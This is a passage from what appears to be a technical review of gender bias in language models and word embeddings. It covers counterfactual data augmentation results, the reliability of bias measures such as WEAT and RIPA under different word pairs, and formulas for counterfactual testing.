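A model that generates text can show bias in ways that a coreference system can't, such as by mentioning men more often. Dinan and colleagues found that their dialogue model exaggerated the male skew of LIGHT, a dataset of conversations from a fantasy game. Even where the only gendered words in the human reply were female, 78% of the gendered words in the untreated model's replies were male. One reply was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

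Training on swapped dialogue lowered the 78% to 56%. Where the human reply had no gendered words, the male share fell from 88% to 71%. The generated replies overlapped with the human ones about as much as before.

The treated model also used fewer gendered words overall. In the cases where people had used only female words, gendered words made up 4.0% of the human replies, 2.4% of the untreated model's and 1.2% of the treated model's. This may be because the model searches for the most probable reply. If "king" has a probability of 8% and training splits it evenly between "king" and "queen", each has 4%, and a neutral word with 5% is now more probable than either. If so, part of the improvement came from the model using neutral words instead of gendered ones.

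Dinan and colleagues got much closer to the human pattern by combining counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) with new dialogues written by crowdworkers and a marker that tells the model which kinds of gendered words to use. With all three, only 7% of the model's gendered words were male when the human reply had only female ones. But the marker in that test came from the human reply, so it already indicated which gender to mention. In a separate test with the marker set to neutral, people found the speaker's gender harder to guess than with the untreated model, and they found the replies just as engaging.

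Gupta and colleagues used swapped text in distillation, training a smaller "student" model to imitate GPT-2, the "teacher". A student learns partly from text and partly from the teacher's probabilities, so swapping only the text leaves the teacher's stereotypes in place. The researchers therefore also altered the probabilities. For each possible next word, they took the higher of the teacher's probabilities for the original and swapped text, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

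Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 4% after "She works as a" and 1% after "He works as a", and gives "engineer" 1% and 3% respectively. After this step, and before rescaling, the student's targets are 4% for "nurse" and 3% for "engineer" after either pronoun.

To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 10,195 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia about 18 groups of professions. For each group, they divided the number of male-leaning texts by the number of female-leaning ones, or the reverse if that gave a number above one. A ratio of 1 means an even split.

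| Student model | Average balance | Least balanced group | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 0.24 | 40.9 |
| Altered probabilities | 0.57 | 0.31 | 41.1 |
| Swapped text | 0.75 | 0.50 | 40.9 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41.7 |

Training on swapped text improved balance far more than altering the teacher's probabilities did, with almost no increase in perplexity. Combining the two worked best. Fine-tuning the full-sized GPT-2 on swapped text without a teacher also reached a balance of 0.90, but perplexity rose from 25.2 to 28.6. Some of that rise may come from the extra training, because altering the probabilities alone raised perplexity to 27.0.

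Srivastava and colleagues used CDA to counter a side effect of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has much influence on a model. Developers provide this guarantee by capping the size of the adjustment that each example makes to the model and adding random noise. Unfamiliar text produces larger adjustments, so the cap cuts more from them. In this study, the unfamiliar text included passages with many female words.

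Before fine-tuning, DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2, wrote more toxic text after prompts about women than after prompts about men, by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning left the gap at 0.016, but private fine-tuning raised it to between 0.052 and 0.087. The researchers then swapped 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training text. The more they swapped, the less privacy increased bias, though the relationship was strong for some measures and weak for others, such as the sentiment of the generated text. In a side experiment, the toxicity gap was 0.027 without privacy protection and 0.098 with it. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduced the latter to 0.065, removing just under half of the increase.

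### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hossain and colleagues, whose work with first names appeared earlier, also trained BERT further on swapped pronouns. They took news sentences that contained a pronoun and one of 60 occupations, added the swapped versions, and went through the resulting 6,500 or so sentences 200 times. They then had the model fill the gap at the start of 51 sentence patterns, such as "\_ is determined to be a successful engineer". Their score is

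$$\frac{1}{60} \sum_{j=1}^{60} \left| \frac{1}{51} \sum_{i=1}^{51} \log_2 \frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}} \right|$$

where *i* is the sentence pattern and *j* the occupation. A score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as probable as the other, and 0 means that they are equally probable.

| | Before | After | Typical ratio before | Typical ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
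| BERT base, he/she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| BERT base, his/her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| BERT large, he/she | 1.98 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BERT large, his/her | 2.55 | 0.47 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

These are some of the largest reductions in the literature, and they took only a few thousand sentences. As with the names, though, the test reused the gendered words and occupations from the training sentences, so the results are close to the best case for the method. The study did not include a model trained for as long on unswapped sentences, so it can't show how much of the change is due to the swap.

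Both versions of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 92% to 93% accuracy. Training on swapped text changed this by less than one percentage point in every experiment. This suggests that the training did little general damage, but classifying film reviews rarely depends on information about gender.

Parihar and colleagues reported much higher costs in February 2026. Context-CDA, their method for making swapped sentences more natural, has four steps:

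1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, using a published list.
2. Have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context.
3. Discard the 30% of rewritten sentences about which the smaller model is most uncertain.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

The third step uses semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. The program generates several versions of a sentence and groups those that imply each other. If all the versions fall into one group, uncertainty is low, even when the wording differs. If they fall into many groups, the sentence is ambiguous and the program is more likely to discard it.

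The researchers treated five models: BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT, GPT-2, T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another) and Llama-3.2-1B. They tested them with CrowS-Pairs and with StereoSet, in which each sentence has three possible completions: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is meaningless. The stereotype score is how often, as a percentage, the model rates the stereotyped completion as more likely than the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is how often it rates a meaningful completion as more likely than the meaningless one, so 100 is ideal.

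| | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Plain CDA improved BERT's stereotype score by 1.4 points but lowered its language score by 11.5. As a result, its combined StereoSet score, which rewards doing well on both, fell from 64.0 to 56.7. GPT-2 also lost language ability, but its stereotype score improved enough to raise its combined score from 57.0 to 59.4. Context-CDA raised the combined score to about 66 for both models. On CrowS-Pairs, plain CDA moved BERT from 58.0 to 55.0, while GPT-2 was already close to 50. Context-CDA also reportedly preserved language ability better than plain CDA in the other three models.

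The 11-point loss is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, in which CDA caused almost no loss, but the training procedure may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues and Webster and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that was half original. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models on a narrow collection of news commentary, and bias stabilized only after about 75 to 85 passes through the data. That much repetition could damage a model even without swapped words. Context-CDA did much less damage with the same number of passes, which suggests that the stilted text is part of the problem, although Context-CDA's more varied sentences may also have helped.

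Another way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and train only a small number of added ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) describes doing this with swapped text. Parihar and colleagues list a GPT-2 model from that work with a stereotype score of 60.4 and a language score of 91.0. Their language score for untreated GPT-2 is only 77.5. Debiasing is very unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the two models' scores probably come from different test set-ups and aren't comparable.

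### Swapping to make a model more biased

Whether a swap reduces stereotypes depends on which sentences the program changes. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia sentences that contain one gendered word, such as "aunt", and one word with a gender stereotype, such as "programming". They made one version of the text fit the stereotypes by swapping the gendered word only in sentences that contradicted them, and made another version contradict the stereotypes by swapping it only in sentences that fitted them. They then fine-tuned a copy of BERT on each version.

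| Test | Trained on stereotyped text | Trained on reversed text | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, science and arts | 0.93 | −0.75 | 0 |
| StereoSet | 61.0 | 58.9 | 50 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.9 | 52.8 | 50 |

The researchers ran the experiment to produce two extreme models they could compare in their search for the weights that store gender stereotypes. They found that changing fewer than 0.5% of the weights was enough to shift the bias. The experiment also shows that a faulty filter that skips the wrong sentences could strengthen the associations a developer is trying to weaken.

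The table also shows that narrow tests can mislead. The WEAT score changed sign, but WEAT uses many of the words that the researchers had manipulated. On StereoSet, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, the "reversed" model still preferred the stereotyped completion 59% of the time. Teaching a model that women write programs apparently does little to change its associations between, say, women and emotions.

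### Other tasks and larger models

There is only weak evidence that the benefit of CDA carries over to tasks very different from the training text. It should carry over if CDA changes how a model represents men and women in general.

Classifying biographies by profession is the clearest case where CDA didn't make models fairer. Webster and colleagues saw no improvement in their BERT models, but warned against reading too much into this because they had found wrong labels in the data. Gupta and colleagues also saw no improvement with GPT-2, even in the models that wrote the most balanced text. After ordinary distillation, the classifier's accuracy for men and women in the same profession differed by 10.0 percentage points on average, compared with 10.4 with swapped text and 10.2 when the probabilities were altered as well.

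Training on swapped text also did not make the models' embeddings consistently fairer. Gupta and colleagues used three tests based on WEAT and found that some results improved while others got worse. The full-sized GPT-2 had shown almost no link between gender and science or arts, but after training on swapped text the effect size was 0.75, close to what researchers conventionally call large.

One likely reason is that the classifier is trained on unswapped biographies, where most surgeons are still "he", so it can relearn that pattern however balanced the underlying model is. Deleting words like "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies reduced the difference to 6.6 points in the distilled model, with no loss of accuracy. The coreference results support this explanation, since Zhao and colleagues swapped the text used to train their systems for the task. Hossain and colleagues report that a 2019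 study by an overlapping group also had success with this method on ELMo, an early model whose word vectors depend on context. Someone who wants a fair classifier should probably start with the classifier's own training data.

Swapping listed words still leaves differences that don't involve those words. Biographies of men and women in the same profession can emphasize different things, and no list of pronouns and nouns will remove that difference. Context-CDA, which produces richer sentences, also did no better than plain CDA on the biographies.

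It is also unclear how well these results apply to the chat models most people now use. The largest model in the experiments above is Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and Görge and colleagues tested swapped text on models with up to 8 billion. Srivastava and colleagues used only GPT-2 models because private fine-tuning was too slow and expensive for larger ones, and Hossain and colleagues left models that generate text for future work. None of these studies examined how companies train commercial chat models, so they provide no evidence that companies use swapped text to do so.

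## How the choice of word pairs changes measured bias

Researchers also use gendered word pairs as base pairs to measure how male or female other words are in an embedding. In an embedding learned from Google News, "surgeon" can come out male with she/he as the base pair and female with woman/man. If the words in every pair differed only in gender, any base pair would give much the same result.

### How a pair becomes a score

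In the formulas below, *w* is the vector of the word being tested, *x* is the vector of the female word in a pair, and *y* is the vector of the male word. A positive score indicates a female association and a negative score a male one.

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. WEAT compares average cosines with a set of female words *X* and a set of male words *Y*:

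$$s(w, X, Y) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} \cos(w, x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} \cos(w, y)$$

Its effect size is the gap between two groups of test words, such as arts words *A* and maths words *B*, divided by the standard deviation of all their scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w \in A} s(w, X, Y) - \operatorname{mean}_{w \in B} s(w, X, Y)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w \in A \cup B}\, s(w, X, Y)}$$

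Bolukbasi and colleagues instead combined their ten pairs into one gender direction *g*. They used principal component analysis, which here amounts to finding the vector *u* of length 1 that lines up best with all the differences between female and male words:

$$g = \arg\max_{\|u\| = 1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (x_i - y_i)\big)^2$$

The projection score of a word is then *w* · *g*. For a whole embedding, they averaged the size of the scores over a set *N* of neutral words:

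$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. When *c* is near zero, the measure counts a weak gender association almost as heavily as a strong one. With *c* = 1, the Google News embedding scored 0.08 on 327 occupations.

A single direction only approximates the ten differences, because they aren't parallel. In the original work, *g* accounted for about 60% of the variation among them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues got a little over 40% with their own embeddings, so they also tried removing two directions.

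Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). With one pair, it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w; x, y) = \frac{w \cdot (x - y)}{\|x - y\|}$$

RIPA keeps the word vectors at their original lengths, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on their length. When there are several word pairs, RIPA uses the same kind of direction as *g*.

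### One word, two answers

Suppose an embedding represents each word with two numbers, and that "surgeon" is (2, 1), "she" is (1, 5), "he" is (4, 1), "woman" is (3, 6) and "man" is (3, 1).

| Pair | Female minus male | RIPA of "surgeon" | WEAT association |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | (−3, 4) | (2 × −3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = −0.4 | −0.36 |
| woman/man | (0, 5) | (2 × 0 + 1 × 5) / 5 = 1 | −0.19 |

Under RIPA, "surgeon" scores as male with one word pair and female with the other, even though the two pairs' difference vectors point in broadly the same direction (their cosine is 0.8). Under the WEAT association, which uses cosines, it scores as male with both pairs. The vector for "woman" is about twice as long as the vector for "man", which affects RIPA but not the WEAT association.

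Projection debiasing removes the gender direction from a neutral word:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

With she/he as the only pair, *g* is (−0.6, 0.8) and "surgeon" becomes (1.76, 1.32). A researcher who then measured its bias with she/he would get a score of exactly zero, but one who used woman/man would find that the score had risen from 1 to 1.32.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even "male" fell on the female side of their gender direction, though less far along it than "female", and suggested that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. Because of this, their method first centres each listed pair so that its two words fall on opposite sides of zero, then makes them equally distant from neutral words.

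Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection debiasing works in a limited sense for embeddings that approximate a table of how strongly words occur together. If the approximation were perfect, removing the differences between the words in a set of pairs would have the same effect as training on text that links every neutral word equally to both words of each pair. CDA aims for much the same balance by changing the training text.

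The proof covers only the word pairs in the chosen set, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman". The proof also requires removing the difference for every pair in the set, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the one direction that best fitted their ten pairs. They also rescaled their vectors to length 1 beforehand, and the proof doesn't hold for vectors rescaled this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the restriction to particular pairs might explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort debiased words by gender.

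### 320 professions and ten pairs

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of pair affects measured bias. They scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs and compared four measures: direct bias, the WEAT association, RIPA and a measure from Gonen and Goldberg. The last takes a word's 100 nearest neutral neighbours, subtracts the number of male-leaning ones from the number of female-leaning ones, and divides by 100. With one pair and vectors of length 1, direct bias and the WEAT association are the same, so they share a row in the table.

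Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. "Large changes" are cases where switching word pairs moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues estimated the standard deviation from about 48,000 common words.

| Measure | Kappa between the ten pairs | Large changes | Kappa with gender of animal words | Kappa with stereotyped traits |
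|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias / WEAT association | 0.45 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Neighbours | 0.29 | 71% | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction of bias with all ten pairs under direct bias or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbour measure. The "surgeon" example is a RIPA result. A score close to zero can change sign after a trivial shift, so the large changes in score are stronger evidence than the flips that the choice of pairs matters.

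Small changes in word form also affected measured bias. With she/he, direct bias was male for "surgeon" but female for "surgeons". Under RIPA, results for she/he and She/He mostly agreed (kappa 0.80), but results for gal/guy and Gal/Guy hardly agreed (0.04), perhaps because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names.

The angles between the pairs' difference vectors explain much of this disagreement. The average cosine between the difference vectors of the ten pairs was 0.5, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees. If a word's vector points in a random direction, two difference vectors 60 degrees apart will give it opposite signs one time in three. This gives a kappa of about 0.33, close to what Zhang and colleagues found. The geometry also explains why the choice of formula mattered less than the choice of pair. With the same pair, RIPA and direct bias agreed on the professions with an average kappa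 of 0.83.

The last two columns show how the measures did on words with an expected answer. The animal words are 26 terms such as "lioness" and "rooster". Some errors on these are forgivable, since "lion" and "dog" can refer to either sex. The traits come from a 1974 questionnaire on qualities considered desirable in men or women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". The best pair for traits was mother/father, at about 0.45 under every measure, while woman/man did little better than chance. But mother/father did badly on the animal words, so no pair was best for both sets.

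Zhang and colleagues also questioned the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "computer programmer" and adds the vector for "woman". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar (cosine 0.77) that the result stays near "computer programmer", and the answer is likely to be a word that was already close to it. "Homemaker" is fairly close, at 0.50. The same arithmetic completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". The analogy is therefore poor evidence of bias, although the embedding could still be biased.

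### Averaging over many pairs

Researchers can average the scores from many pairs instead of relying on one. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, did this with 23 pairs, including the ten from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia and two collections of Reddit discussions, using two algorithms, and repeated each training run 32 times with different random starting points.

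Their results look more reassuring than those of Zhang and colleagues. Scores mostly stayed consistent from one training run to the next, especially for common words. Pairs of singular words, such as girl/boy, gave steadier scores than plural pairs. Scores from different pairs were also generally consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing, was usually at least 0.7, the conventional threshold.

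The two studies don't really conflict, because alpha describes the whole set of pairs and rises as the set grows. If the scores from *n* pairs vary equally and have an average correlation of *r* with each other, then

$$\alpha = \frac{n r}{1 + (n - 1) r}$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between them gives an alpha of 0.7. So the average can be dependable even when individual pairs often disagree, which is a good reason to use more than one. But averaging doesn't remove a fault that all the pairs share. For example, 23 pairs of family words would consistently measure something about families as well as gender.

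Du and colleagues found much less agreement between the formulas. Direct bias, RIPA and the neighbour measure generally had low consistency for a given word or pair, though their scores for words correlated between 0.84 and 0.92. Some of the disagreement may come from the formulas' different scales. The choice of embedding algorithm accounted for about 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed on a word.

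### Lists borrowed from earlier papers

Researchers often measure bias with word lists taken from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of words, which they call "seeds", from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. The lists cover gender, race, class and other subjects, and seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work.

As an example, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether women are portrayed more negatively in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history and biography books. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of each kind and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words such as "abuse" and "filth". The romance scores were similar for all six lists, but the history and biography scores varied widely, so the scholar could find a clear difference between the genres or none, depending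 on the list.

One of the six lists consists of stereotyped jobs such as "nanny" and "librarians", so it should give different results from lists of words like "woman" and "sister". This explains some of the spread in measured bias, but a researcher would still have to notice that a published "female" list contained no words that are female by definition.

Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled Bolukbasi and colleagues' 20 words into new pairs, such as she/boy and woman/his. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other with the original pairs, but no direction stood out after shuffling. The words at the two ends of the top direction also no longer divided clearly into male and female.

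A simplified example shows why. Suppose that "she" is the sum of a pronoun part *P* and a female part *F*, and "he" is *P* plus a male part *M*. Likewise, "mother" and "father" are a family part *K* plus *F* or *M*. With the correct pairs, both differences equal *F* − *M*. If "she" goes with "father" and "mother" with "he", they become

$$\text{she} - \text{father} = (F - M) + (P - K)$$

$$\text{mother} - \text{he} = (F - M) - (P - K)$$

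If *F* − *M* and *P* − *K* are at right angles, principal component analysis returns whichever is longer. If *P* − *K* is longer, the "gender direction" separates pronouns from family words. WEAT avoids this problem because it averages the female words and the male words before comparing them, so how the words are paired doesn't affect its result.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues, 2022), a reproduction, supports the finding. The original code wasn't public, so the team rewrote it, and they confirmed most of the results. On a small collection of *New York Times* articles, the direction from shuffled pairs put "she" and "his" next to each other. Even the correct pairs gave a rather odd direction, with "pitcher" and "catcher" among the words at the male end. The articles date from spring 2016, so the direction evidently reflected baseball as well as gender.

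**Coherence.** To check whether two lists are distinct enough to be useful, Antoniak and Mimno calculated what they call coherence:

1. Find the direction that runs from one list to the other.
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with that direction.
3. Take the difference between the two lists' average ranks, and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.

In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two lists with average ranks of 500 and 9,500 would have a coherence of about 0.9. The lists would lie near opposite ends of the ranking, with most other words between them.

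On Wikipedia text, a set of eight female and eight male words, mostly for family members (sister/brother, aunt/uncle), scored 0.909. The long list by Zhao and colleagues, which begins with countrywoman/countryman and sororal/fraternal, scored only 0.375. On the newspaper articles, van der Togt and colleagues got 0.968 for the family words.

The long list can still be useful for swapping despite its poor score. In a swap, each pair matters in proportion to how often its words occur, so he/she accounts for most of the changes and brideprice/dowry for almost none. When researchers average the vectors to measure bias, each entry counts equally, so "brideprice" has as much influence as any common word on the list, even though a vector learned from a handful of sentences is unreliable. "Hosts" and "governors" also add meanings unrelated to men. Including "sororal" may help a swap but probably makes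 a measurement worse.

High coherence shows only that a direction separates the words that define it, so it doesn't guarantee a good gender measure. A set of career words and a set of family words scored 0.933, slightly higher than the male and female sets. Antoniak and Mimno also reported that similar lists give weaker directions, but in the reproduction this trend was nearly absent or slightly reversed for the Goodreads reviews. Their advice doesn't depend on that result. They recommend that researchers find out where a list came from, check how common its words are, compare it with alternatives and publish it in full.

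### Common and rare words

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a large difference in frequency between the words in a pair also affects WEAT. The length of a word's vector depends partly on how common the word is, and WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word has a dot product of 1 with both "she" and "he", but the vectors for "she" and "he" have lengths 2 and 2.5. Dividing by these lengths gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the neutral word appears female. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that the two words in pairs like woman/man are about equally common in most text, which would make the problem minor for gender.

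Word counts in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) suggest otherwise. The table shows the counts for English Wikipedia.

| Pair | Female word | Male word | Male uses per female use |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 3,517,570 | 11,815,189 | 3.4 |
| woman/man | 236,954 | 443,881 | 1.9 |
| daughter/son | 294,043 | 541,828 | 1.8 |
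| sister/brother | 179,511 | 287,544 | 1.6 |
| girl/boy | 141,616 | 124,326 | 0.9 |
| female/male | 282,159 | 181,471 | 0.6 |
| hers/his | 5,706 | 9,603,118 | 1,683 |

Researchers isolated the effect of frequency by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia five times and training embeddings on the results. Shuffling removes every real association, so a sound measure should show no bias. Yet the average difference in cosines still made common words look male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With one of the two algorithms, rare words looked female. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports a similar effect on word similarity in shuffled text and concludes that using cosines isn't the cause, so a different formula may not be enough to fix it.

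This also complicates comparisons of text before and after swapping. CDA makes "he" and "she" equally common, so a bias score could fall partly because the words no longer differ in frequency. The effect was probably small in Hall Maudslay and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia, where the naive swap hardly changed the WEAT scores.

Valentini and colleagues recommend a measure that uses word counts directly:

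$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{near a female word})}{P(w \mid \text{near a male word})}$$

In shuffled text, this score had a slight male skew but no clear link with frequency. It depends only on which words appear near each other, so phrases like "male nurse" can distort it.

### How far careful choices help

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend RIPA and projection debiasing if researchers choose the words properly, but criticise WEAT as too easy to manipulate. In their example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the word pair is masculine/feminine, but more female when it is woman/man. Both effect sizes are 2, the maximum, but this is inevitable with one test word on each side, because the standard deviation is then always half the gap between the two scores. Normal WEAT tests use more words, so the example exaggerates how easily WEAT can be manipulated.

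"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" argues that RIPA should be much more stable, because word pairs with roughly the same difference vector should give roughly the same score. It suggests that replacing man/woman with king/queen would have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, the measured gender bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 professions (28%). The reasoning is sound for pairs with matching difference vectors, but real pairs don't match closely enough.

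To choose which words to debias by projection, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier for gendered words, but it wrongly included "wolf_cub" and left out "godfather". Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that uses two directions, a gender direction from true pairs such as man/woman and a stereotype direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor/midwife. They debiased a word only if it lay further along the stereotype direction than along the gender direction.

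Among strongly gendered analogies, the new rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate ones, such as king/queen, and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The original classifier preserved 16.5% and 80.0%, respectively. Both used the same projection, so the difference came from the choice of words. Changing the words doesn't solve indirect bias, which the analogies don't test.

Some evidence also suggests that the she/he pair measures something real. In the original study, occupations' she/he scores correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were, and at 0.81 with scores from a different embedding. Correlations across hundreds of words can be informative even if the score for a single word, such as "surgeon", isn't.

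Reporting results for several pairs shows how uncertain a bias score is. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) does this by giving the lowest, median and highest RIPA score for each word. It compares CDS with a new method, and neither produced scores consistently closer to zero, though CDS produced the least gendered vectors slightly more often. Even a stable score may be a poor guide to bias in the systems people build with an embedding. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that WEAT scores didn't predict bias in applications.

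### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used embeddings with one fixed vector per word. Current language models also compute vectors that change with the sentence, so "she" has many vectors. Researchers still build gender measures from small word lists. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), for example, scores terms in a large language model's embedding space by comparing them with just "male" and "man" on one side and "female" and "woman" on the other. Such a test seems worth repeating with other words, given the results for older embeddings.

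Context-dependent vectors also make it possible to rely less on a few word pairs. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of BERT, finds the gender direction by training a classifier on thousands of these vectors, so a single unusual sense of "man" should matter much less.

Broad patterns seem to hold up better than scores for individual words. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 words and phrases in 12 models, from older embeddings to recent generative models. In all 12, more abstract terms had more male associations, but the correlation between maleness and concreteness ranged from −0.07 to −0.23. When phrases were excluded, one model showed a small effect in the opposite direction.

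The choice of pairs can also matter less than the wording of the test sentences. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* compared 94 gendered pairs with seven common ones in models that fill in missing words. With the shorter list, the scores fell and a couple of results lost statistical significance, but the effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. Changing the sentence wording had a much larger effect. For the trait "empathy", the large version of BERT scored 2.49 with one group of sentence patterns and 0.07 with another.

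According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), large language models used neutral and sometimes female pronouns more often, and male ones less often, when a prompt clearly signalled a test of gender bias. The size of the shift depended on the scoring method. Counting the pronouns a model wrote often exaggerated small changes, because a slight shift in probability can change "he" to "they".

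## Testing models on gender-swapped text

A researcher tests a model on gender-swapped text by giving it the original and the swapped version and comparing the results. Only the gendered words differ, so a difference in the results suggests that the model is responding to gender. The difference can also come from a clumsy swap or from chance, and sometimes the model is right to respond differently.

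### The average difference

Lu and colleagues define bias for a set *D* of matched pairs, where *a* is an original text, *b* is its swapped version and *s* is the model's score:

$$B(D) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(a,b) \in D} \big(s(a) - s(b)\big)$$

For a coreference system, *s* is the strength of the link between a pronoun and an occupation in sentences such as "The engineer was promoted because he was hardworking". For a language model, *s* is the log probability of the occupation after a beginning such as "He is a". Because the pronoun is already given, it doesn't matter that "he" is more common than "she" in the training text.

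The table shows the scores behind their doctor and nurse example.

| | "doctor" | "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| After "He is a" | −9.72 | −8.99 |
| After "She is a" | −9.77 | −8.97 |
| Difference | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The average of the two differences is 0.015, but their average size is 0.035. For a total over a collection 𝒟 of such sets, one for each occupation, Lu and colleagues therefore ignore the sign of each set's bias:

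$$B(\mathcal{D}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \big|B(D)\big|$$

Keeping or dropping the signs made a large difference for one of the coreference systems. After training on swapped text, its bias was 0.07 with the signs kept and 0.93 without them. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the bias was almost gone. Before this training, the two figures were 2.74 and 2.95, so nearly all of the bias favoured men.

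Differences can still cancel within an occupation, because the formula drops the sign only after averaging over sentences. For example, replacing "he" with "she" might raise a system's score by one point for "The nurse cried because he was sad" and lower it by one point for "The nurse was promoted because he was hardworking". The bias for "nurse" is then zero, although gender affected both scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) avoid this by taking the size of the difference for each text before averaging. They tested classifiers that detect toxic comments by swapping words for social groups, such as "gay" and "straight".

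### Reversing a whole collection

Zhao and colleagues tested two coreference systems on ordinary text, using the OntoNotes development set and a gender-swapped copy of it. They swapped the text because OntoNotes mentions too few women to compare passages about men with passages about women. Both systems had trained on text with codes in place of names, but not on gender-swapped copies.

| F1 score | Original text | Gender-reversed text |
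|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| Older, feature-based system | 61.3 | 60.3 |

The researchers considered the neural system's drop in performance insignificant and concluded that systems often ignore gender when a text offers enough other clues. The same system was clearly biased on WinoBias, which deliberately removes most of those clues.

They called the result a lower bound on bias because the swapping program may have caused some of the mistakes. But mistakes caused by bad swaps are not due to gender, so the result seems to be an upper bound instead.

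The bias could still be larger than the table suggests, because the F1 score covers every entity in the text, including companies and places, which a swap doesn't change. If only a tenth of the links depended on someone's gender, an overall loss of 0.5 points would mean a loss of about 5 points on those links.

### Bad swaps and chance

Let *x*\* be the version of a text *x* that a careful person would write for the other gender, and *c*(*x*) the version that the program writes. The measured difference then has two parts:

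$$s(x) - s(c(x)) = \big[s(x) - s(x^*)\big] + \big[s(x^*) - s(c(x))\big]$$

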